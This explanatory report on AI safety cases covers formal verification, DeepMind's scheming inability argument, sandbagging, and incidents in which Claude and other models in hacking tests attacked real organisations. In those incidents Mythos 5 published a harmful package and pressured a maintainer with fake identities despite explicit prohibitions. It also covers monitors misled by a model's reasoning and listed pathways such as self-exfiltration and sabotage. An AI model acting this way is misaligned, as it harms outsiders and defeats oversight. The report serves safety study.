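An unsound verifier might certify a risk of one in a million when the model implies one in 100. Both proposals guard well against this with a small, separate proof checker like Lean's kernel. Engineers can run several checkers in case one has a bug.

This protection doesn't extend to verifiers at the middle levels, which produce estimates. Ammann accepts that nobody can fully trust such an estimate at any given moment, because the computation may not yet have reached the most dangerous possibilities.

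The table gives made-up values for the grid, using δ for the chance of each failure and h for the risk of serious harm if that failure happens. The backup cuts h tenfold for errors in the model and the verifier, assuming engineers checked the backup with a different model and a different verifier.

| Source of risk | δ | h without backup | Risk without backup | Risk with backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
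| Certified bound | – | – | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| World model omits a mechanism | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Specification omits a harm | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Verifier is unsound | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Total | | | 0.002011 | 0.001102 |

The backup lowers the total by only about 45%, because it doesn't address the specification. The total is more than a thousand times the certified bound.

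### Can anyone model people and biology well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) accepts that proofs work for software but does not expect strong guarantees about the physical world in the near term. Engineers verified software for the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered mistakes in the code but not whether the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

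Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require proof that a sequence is safe for people. According to Dickson, precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Data on the starting conditions would also be scarce. Google's scientists spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 million gigabytes.

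Ammann replies that a model can be safe to rely on without being precise. It needs to be a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything that could happen, and perhaps much that couldn't. An engineer may be able to show that a machine stays below 50 degrees without knowing its exact temperature. For a virus, Ammann would ask only whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and reject the sequence if the answer might be yes. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

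That is a much smaller task than simulating a body, though Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving that DNA is safe is far beyond current science. The task also covers only one kind of harm, and Dickson notes that a DNA sequence can cause harm in other ways. A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues had also proposed a narrower goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That goal is much easier to specify, but it wouldn't cover unlisted pathogens.

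Another commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone could make a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A grid may not require one. Customers affect its frequency mainly through the electricity they draw or supply, which their connections limit. The effects of a chatbot's answer have no such limit, because a reader might do almost anything with it. A model that allowed for every possible reaction would probably make every answer look unsafe. Ammann agrees that chatbots are a poor fit and recommends the method for grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well.

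Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI becomes able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, it must be possible to build accurate world models. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of one plan, while a safety bound has to cover everything that might go wrong.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that the method only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches the world, and would rather study threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. Reviewers of the grid model could look up what it assumes about solar panels, but they would still have to know enough about the panels to see that the assumption was wrong.

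Dickson also asks how a user would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, but accepts that users would then have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple put these ideas into practice as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could do valuable work, in areas such as energy, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

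Some of the programme's assumptions then failed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for the programme, because general models would probably soon have many of the same abilities. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that the £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Gatekeepers also can't protect anyone from models that people run without them, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

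Ammann has since taken over as director, and the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the existing ones finish. One team interviewed more than 80 specialists in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals also invited teams to test security claims by attacking them.

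The tools are meant to let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together. Ammann's thesis calls for a common language for describing software, physical processes and uncertainty, and a database that can reject changes submitted without a valid proof. Other tools would help people find hidden assumptions. In late 2026 ARIA was still building and testing the tools, and guaranteed control of a power grid remained a goal. The programme is due to end in 2027.

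### What cheap proof makes easier

AI has greatly reduced the work needed to prove things about software, as the Signal project showed. This would make it practical for engineers to verify the grid's backup controller, the monitor and the software that connects them. They could also recheck the main controller whenever the model changed, or test it against hundreds of models with different assumptions about solar panels.

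Making proofs easier to produce may also help with controllers that contain neural networks. One method is to train a second network to act as a certificate. For example, it might assign each state of the grid a number that measures its distance from stable operation. If the number falls at every step until the grid is stable, the controller must be bringing it back to normal. Finding a suitable function is hard, but AI can search for one, and checking the result is much easier.

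Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not to help with the models and specifications they depend on until it was too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts write those models and specifications, much as they already help programmers write code. She does not want to automate the modelling completely, because an AI system's mistakes or deliberate deception could then enter the assumptions. People would need to be able to audit the result.

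She accepts in her thesis that as more is proved, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA has funded research on how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable, such as whether a controller may ever cut off a town's power. No number of proofs about the grid model would reveal that the solar panels disconnect at 49.7 hertz, so someone has to test the panels or ask the manufacturers.

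## Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the ability to scheme

An AI developer doesn't need a model of the whole world if its system lacks the skills to cause serious damage. A safety argument based on this lack of skills is called an inability argument, and it is meant to hold even if the system has harmful goals.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend. Phuong and colleagues set out this inability argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*.

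### Two skills that scheming would require

Google DeepMind's top claim is that a model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes the two branches of DeepMind's argument. The first is that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is a model's ability to learn and use facts about its own situation, such as how people oversee it. The second branch is that the model lacks at least one of these skills.

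If both branches of the argument are right, the models cannot scheme, because scheming requires two abilities and a model that lacks either one cannot do it.

DeepMind supports the claim about stealth by comparing AI models with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight should need similar skill to do either. DeepMind cites expert opinion to support the claim about situational awareness.

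To show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the skills to scheme, DeepMind gave it five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The model did badly on a test of covering up its actions and on another of getting past a monitor, and it did not reliably show situational awareness. DeepMind concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming. However, the model did better than the humans it was compared with on two of the five stealth tests, and in one test current models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56% of the time without detection.

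The argument relies on three main background assumptions. The tests must represent what a scheming model would have to do. The model must show its full ability in them, because a model that deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, will look safer than it is. And the model must not be able to make up for a missing skill with a strategy unavailable to humans, such as working faster than anyone can check. DeepMind acknowledged doubts about all three assumptions but expected the argument to hold in the near future.

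### A review by safety engineers

Barrett and five colleagues each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the case and had little contact with DeepMind. They listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised. DeepMind had not estimated the risk from those ten or explained why it was acceptable. Under the defeater method described for the Nimrod, the top claim therefore remains unsupported.

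Some of the problems concern what the claim means. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

The reviewers challenged the claim about stealth with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, losing over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own threshold, and nobody was scheming in either case. But the CrowdStrike outage shows that one change by a trusted organisation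 can cause severe harm without stealth, and someone could presumably make such a change on purpose.

A model also needs less skill if its surroundings supply what it lacks. For example, it doesn't have to work out how a company oversees it if its instructions include that information. The reviewers therefore want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both skills. This is an objection to the first branch, since lacking one skill would be enough if a model needed both.

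The tests also cover a narrow range of situations. In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. Most of the tests take place in a single session, so they don't cover what a model might learn over weeks of use. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers think only two give meaningful support to DeepMind's claim.

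Barrett and colleagues judge that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show these skills in DeepMind's tests, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks them in real use.

They judge DeepMind's case by the standard for deploying a system, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for that purpose or meant it as research. That standard is harsh for a research paper. For instance, they note that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no behavioural test could establish. They accept that the gaps reflect the state of the field and praise DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests.

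Feakins and colleagues object to AI safety cases that concentrate on release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, not because the planes don't crash in tests. An inability argument is especially open to this criticism because its main evidence is that a finished model failed some tests.

### Whether a customer could reuse the argument

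Makers of safety-critical equipment often build on a supplier's safety case for one of the parts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines whether DeepMind's argument could be used this way. Its example is an imaginary company, RobotCorp, that wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write the software for its robots, which work alongside people.

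The argument was of little use to RobotCorp. The company would not accept a single death or a loss above $10 million, so it needed to know about much smaller harms than the argument covers. The argument also assumes that Google's own staff oversee the model, and a customer who buys the model does not get that oversight. The study concludes that DeepMind's case was really a control argument, one that relies on people and safeguards to stop a model from causing harm even if it tries.

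The study lists 18 defeaters for RobotCorp's safety case. Eleven concern the part taken from DeepMind, and all eleven stayed unresolved. It rates three of these as highly severe for that part of the case:

- A model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.
- Tools, memory and accumulated information might give a deployed model more stealth than the tested model had.
- The claims about stealth and situational awareness rest on the same kind of test.

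The last of these weakens an apparent strength of DeepMind's argument, which is that it holds even if the model lacks only one of the two skills. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stealth tests have missed a dangerous skill, and the same chance for the awareness tests. If these errors are independent, the chance that both sets are wrong is 1%. But if a model that holds back in one set also holds back in the other, the chance could be close to 10%.

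RobotCorp replaced the assumption about oversight with its own controls. It would check every change the agent makes to its code, use checking tools with different blind spots, examine changes together as well as individually, and suspend the agent and withdraw its work if it detects scheming. These measures are described in the safety case as "jointly sufficient", but they are only if no single failure can defeat several of them. For example, if the coding agent had helped to write the checking tools, they might all miss the same faults. This defeater is rated highly severe in the study, and it also stayed open.

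RobotCorp had no evidence yet that its controls would work, so the study changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the controls.

### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues did not put numbers on their confidence in DeepMind's argument because the necessary judgements were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Barrett had led an earlier attempt to quantify confidence in a different inability argument, that a model poses no unacceptable risk of helping people carry out cyberattacks (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 2025).

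The study concentrated on one small part of the safety case, the claim that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and shut the model down within one more. Each of these three steps needs evidence and an assumption that the evidence is relevant. The claim also assumes that no time is lost between steps, which makes seven components that all have to hold.

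The study tried two ways of combining the confidence in each component. One multiplies the values, which assumes that the components are independent. The other, the sum of doubts, adds up the doubt about each component and subtracts the total from 100%. With made-up values between 60% and 90% for the three steps and their evidence, multiplication gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. The sum of doubts gave zero, because the doubts came to more than 100%.

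For 95% confidence overall, each of the seven components needs about 99.3% by either method. When the doubts are added, seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%. A full safety case has many more components, and with 100, each would need 99.95%. According to the study, it is doubtful that anyone could justify such figures for claims about the future, such as the claim that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day.

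For estimates of this kind, the study used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Its experts were 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing roles such as economist and policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions, their probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than those of the forecasting site Metaculus did.

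The panel then considered eight defeaters for the cyber case. It gave seven of them a 62 to 73% chance of being valid, but gave only a 19% chance to the eighth, that models might scheme and get round attempts to draw out their abilities. The figures varied little when the researchers repeated the process, but this shows only that the method is consistent, because fifty copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so the 19% does not reflect later evidence about scheming.

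Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. The study cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. It still recommends assessing confidence systematically, mainly because the process improves the safety case. It also calls for common guidelines and for people outside the company to look for defeaters. Developers should start with the defeaters that are most likely to be valid, take the least effort to investigate or would force the biggest changes.

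### Models that notice tests or hold back

Test scores alone can't show whether a model lacks situational awareness or has it and is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Barrett and colleagues make this point in their review of DeepMind's case. They found no measures against sandbagging, and argue that a model with even modest situational awareness would have a reason to underperform in tests designed to detect it.

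Recognising a test is a form of situational awareness, so if a model can do this, it is harder to claim that it lacks situational awareness. The argument then depends on the stealth tests alone, and a model that recognised those tests could hold back on them.

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of tasks when testers describe them as routine programming, but only 10% when they describe the same tasks as a safety test. If the company treats any score below 20% as proof of inability, it will conclude that the model lacks the skill only when testers use the second description. Comparing the two scores can expose this kind of holding back, but it can't expose a model that underperforms equally under both descriptions.

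Evidence from 2026 also bears on the claim about stealth. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Companies typically monitor an AI model by having another model review its actions and the reasoning text it writes as it plans.

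DeepMind's argument assumes that ordinary oversight would catch any model less stealthy than the most skilled humans. If models become harder to monitor, they may need less stealth to escape notice, and a poor score in the stealth tests becomes less reassuring. AISI's results describe a general trend, so they do not show that DeepMind was wrong about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### When the argument should expire

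DeepMind limited its argument to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors over about four months. The reviewers consider this limit too informal because it isn't tied to anything measurable. They point out that AI companies are working to improve their models' planning, creativity and ability to understand what people are thinking, which makes the models more useful but could also make them stealthier. They want developers to state in advance which changes to the model, or to how people use it, would mean the argument no longer applies.

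Because a model may hold back on tests, an inability argument should also lapse if the model often recognises tests, or if its score changes substantially when testers change only the stated purpose of a task. The argument is most convincing for a model that fails even much easier versions of the tests and shows no sign of holding back. In the RobotCorp study, Barrett and colleagues expect that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models as their abilities grow. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent showed in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A claim about covert capabilities can still form part of a broader argument, as it does in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026.

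One replacement would be an argument that the model's goals are good enough to make it safe in any setting. The RobotCorp study reports no known safety case of this kind. That leaves control arguments, which must assume that oversight works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that some properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. Control arguments therefore need expiry conditions too.

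RobotCorp's safety case would last three months and apply only to a particular version of the model with particular surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changed, the agent could still propose code, but could not add it to the product until the company had repeated its checks. The study also recommends that AI developers give customers a list of the conditions under which their safety claims hold, as suppliers of railway equipment do.

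RobotCorp would also put physical limits on its robots that no software could override. A limit on a robot arm's force would protect the people nearby whether dangerous code came from a scheming model or an honest mistake, even if the model had not shown its full ability in tests.

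## AI security tests that reached the real internet

An inability argument needs evidence from tests of dangerous skills, and those tests have to be safe to run. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models, during tests of their hacking skills, broke into real organisations' systems. The models were supposed to be working in a sealed simulation, but the simulation had an open connection to the internet.

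### Four incidents with one cause

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must find secret information on a fictional company's network. Irregular, a company that builds such exercises for AI developers, supplied the environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open, and neither company noticed.

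In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database of real records. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it before the repository removed it about an hour later. An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the earliest incident, in January, a preliminary version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

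Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular found OpenAI models had also received internet access by mistake and broken into a real website. Two competing developers had therefore relied on the same supplier to keep their tests isolated.

### How one assumption disabled several protections

Anthropic runs these tests without the cyber classifiers that block hacking attempts in its released models, because it wants to measure everything a model can do. It wrote in July that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The assumption that the tests were contained also weakened other protections.

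| Protection | State during the tests | Connection with the assumed isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Switched off | Anthropic considered this safe in a contained environment |
| The model's own caution | Weakened | The prompt described everything as a simulation |
| Limits on targets in the prompt | Missing | A sealed environment would contain no outside targets |
| Monitoring during the run | Not enough to stop the attacks | Tests with only fictional targets seemed low-risk |

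At Fukushima Daiichi, one flood disabled generators, switchgear and batteries that had been working until then. In the AI security tests, people had removed or weakened the protections in advance because they trusted the test environment's isolation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

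Anthropic tested the missing safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that the classifiers in Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three.

Suppose isolation fails in one run in 1,000. If the classifiers miss one attack in 100, a live monitor misses one in 20, and the model goes ahead one time in 10, an attack gets through in one run in 20 million, provided the failures are independent. If the classifiers and the monitor are removed, and the model goes ahead 80% of the time because it has been told that nothing is real, the rate rises to one run in 1,250, which is 16,000 times higher. Restoring the live monitor alone would bring it down to one in 25,000.

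### Whether the models were simply misled

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September it had changed its mind, and it now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

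The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident alone, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time. Anthropic also replayed part of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point, this raised the share of replays in which the model said the internet was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

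The false belief could also spread to a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on the model for information about the environment is a poor check on the model's assumptions about it.

### A search with its own assumption

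Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. It stopped all its cyber tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. The search covered 141,006 runs in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet.

That list was incomplete because Anthropic, to work quickly, had relied on a search by AI agents that missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found these transcripts, which included a record of the fourth incident, in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had again trusted its own account of which environments were connected to the internet, a milder form of the original mistake.

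Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

It is encouraging that the search found all four incidents, but this is weak evidence about how many others it could have missed. A search that overlooks one incident in five would still have a 41% chance of finding all four (0.8⁴), and one that overlooks half would have about a 6% chance. Claude was also reviewing transcripts written by Claude models, so it might accept the same bad reasoning. METR's review is a better safeguard against that, and METR has access to transcripts and staff under its agreement with Anthropic.

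### When the connection was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), by contrast, had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools, and had also switched off the cyber classifiers, according to its *Incident Report*. It ran one set of exercises 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. One of the ten runs involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

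In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance. The institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

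The failed assumption was about how models would behave. The institute had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It had not thought a model with alignment training needed to be told to leave real people alone. Some prompts also made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits, though Mythos 5 misbehaved even in some runs where it had the information it needed.

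This incident suggests that correcting the false statement about internet access would not alone have solved Anthropic's problem. Mythos 5 had real access here, and no misconfiguration hid it, but the model still described real people as simulated.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much evidence would stop the model. They replayed the attack in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Once the summary included about four, the model usually said, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every observed replay. When the researchers added a section explicitly prohibiting the attack, the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 replays.

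Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would cause harm. People who write safety arguments therefore can't assume that a model that gives the right answer about an action will refrain from it during a long task.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused its external cyber tests, and briefly its internal ones, while it built a classifier to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Partners must now check the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the exercise is solvable, and monitor runs in real time.

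They must also write limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies when a misconfigured environment makes "You do not have internet access" false. But instructions alone are a weak protection. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder of the permitted targets, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance from the Australian government, likewise cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

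The UK institute paused its riskiest tests and promised tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and better test design. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of its work. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. The institute also searched its old tests for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

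### Safety performance indicators

Checking an assumption before a test doesn't show that it stays true. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, recommends using safety performance indicators to detect when an assumption stops being true. They are part of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim in a safety case, and if the measurement crosses a set threshold, the claim is false.

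For example, a safety case for a self-driving car might claim that the car comes within a metre of a cyclist on fewer than one in 10,000 passes. The indicator is the measured rate of these close passes. If the rate rises above one in 10,000, the claim is false, even if the car has never hit anyone. Meanwhile, an ordinary performance figure, such as the average distance between breakdowns, could keep improving.

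For a security test, the claim "this environment has no internet access" is too imprecise, because the model usually runs on a computer elsewhere and the test environment has to connect to it. A more precise claim is that no machine in the exercise can exchange data with any outside system except through the permitted connection to the model.

| Measurement | When | The claim is false if | What it could miss |
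|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts by an automatic probe on every machine to contact a server the testers own | Before each run and every minute during it | One attempt succeeds | A route that requires a password the probe lacks |
| Connections recorded at the outer edge of the network | Throughout the run | One goes anywhere other than the model | A route that doesn't pass the recorder |

The threshold is one connection because the claim allows none. The recorder should be outside the environment and should not rely on the model's account of its actions. Testers should also periodically open a connection on purpose, in an environment without a model, to check that both indicators respond. Otherwise, a count of zero might only mean that the recorder is broken.

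Mythos 5 reached the internet with access details it found during the exercise, so a probe without those details might have made the environment look sealed. A recorder covering that route would have crossed the threshold at about the 30th of the model's 1,881 actions. The model did not publish its package until around the 1,400th, which would have left plenty of time to end the run.

The UK institute could not have used this indicator, because it had allowed internet access. It could have claimed instead that a model would act against outsiders in fewer than one run in 1,000. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of two or more such runs among 122 would be about 0.7%, so two would be a reasonable threshold, and the institute had ten. But such runs have already affected someone, so it would be safer to count attempts that a network control had blocked.

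### Updating the safety case during operation

An indicator is useful only if crossing its threshold changes what people are allowed to do. In a continuously updated (or "dynamic") safety case, a failed claim removes support from every claim that depends on it, as an unresolved defeater does in Assurance 2.0. If the claim about isolation failed, so would the argument for switching off the classifiers. Testers would then have to stop or switch the classifiers back on, even if no one remembered that the argument depended on isolation.

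The data can also improve the estimate of δ, the chance that an assumption fails. Suppose testers had assumed that one environment in 1,000 has an open connection, and checks on 200 environments find four that do. The best estimate is now 2%, which makes that part of the risk 20 times higher. After repairing the fault, the testers would need about 3,000 clean checks in a row for 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. Those checks would have to include every supplier, since one supplier could make the same mistake in all its environments.

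Drills can provide evidence about h, the risk once an assumption has failed. Under the Australian guidance, organisations should test their emergency shutdown procedures. If a shutdown takes ten minutes in a drill, the safety case has to cover what a model could do in that time.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends a similar change for AI in general use, with control depending less on tests before release and more on live data and permission that must be renewed. The UK institute's decision about internet access would have suited this kind of renewal, perhaps whenever a more capable model arrived.

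### Assumptions that indicators cannot watch

Testers can measure a network connection because they know what one looks like. They can't set up an indicator for a hazard that nobody has thought of, but they can count incidents that no claim in the safety case covers. A high count suggests that the threat model is incomplete but doesn't reveal what is missing. Errors in a specification are also hard to detect with indicators derived from it. For example, measuring the power grid's frequency would not have revealed that its controller had cut off a town.

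A model's intentions are harder still to monitor, because the evidence comes from the model. Institute for Security and Technology researchers cite Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts from one main set of behavioural tests, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered whether it was being tested. A low rate of bad behaviour in those tests may therefore not carry over to real use. Indicators that rely on a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable, since UK AISI has found that models are getting harder to monitor. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

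Some failures, such as a collider destroying the Earth, would do all their damage the first time. An indicator that a safety claim should be withdrawn then has to measure some earlier, milder event, which may not occur. The UK institute wrote that it had never before seen a model target real people with deception in its tests, so a count of earlier cases would have been zero until the week of the incident.

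## Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

Anthropic published its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) two weeks after disclosing that its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The report assesses the catastrophic risks posed by Anthropic's models, with sections on misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is a safety argument with eight numbered claims. It covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one called Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff use.

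### How the report divides the harm

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it can influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's description of how its models should behave). Honest mistakes and sloppy code don't count.

The argument tries to limit the expected catastrophic harm from such computations, after allowing for whatever the safeguards prevent. It splits this harm into three parts:

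- harm from naturally arising misalignment, through one of eight listed pathways
- harm from naturally arising misalignment, through any other pathway
- harm from misalignment that a person or an AI system engineered on purpose

In the eight pathways, a model could do poor work on safety research, either in general or at chosen points. It could help future misaligned models by planting weaknesses in code or tampering with training data. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running inside Anthropic without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

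For the listed pathways, Anthropic distinguishes known misalignment, which it has reason to think exists, from unknown misalignment. It then divides severe unknown misalignment in two. Pervasive misalignment affects a wide range of situations, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. The expected harm from each kind is a product of three factors:

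chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with the next factor (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

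In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls these divisions accounting identities. They are true by definition, so all the uncertainty is in the entries. Still, Anthropic has to defend each entry separately under this layout.

### The eight claims

Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The evidence is that models do badly in tests of skills such as hiding their reasoning and disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model with such capabilities might also recognise the tests.

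Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic had seen its models misbehave, but it thought they were trying to do well at their tasks and found no evidence of covert misalignment. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which Mythos 5 targeted a real software maintainer.

Claim 3 is that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four arguments:

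- It had seen nothing of the kind in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways.
- When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice.
- A model would probably not behave badly in use without having shown similar behaviour in training.
- The alignment assessment, Anthropic's investigation of how a model behaves, had found no such problem.

According to the report's headings, the second and third arguments make this misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", and the other two make it "unlikely". Together, the four can support "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent. But each assumes that people would have noticed the misbehaviour, so a single mistake about that would weaken all four.

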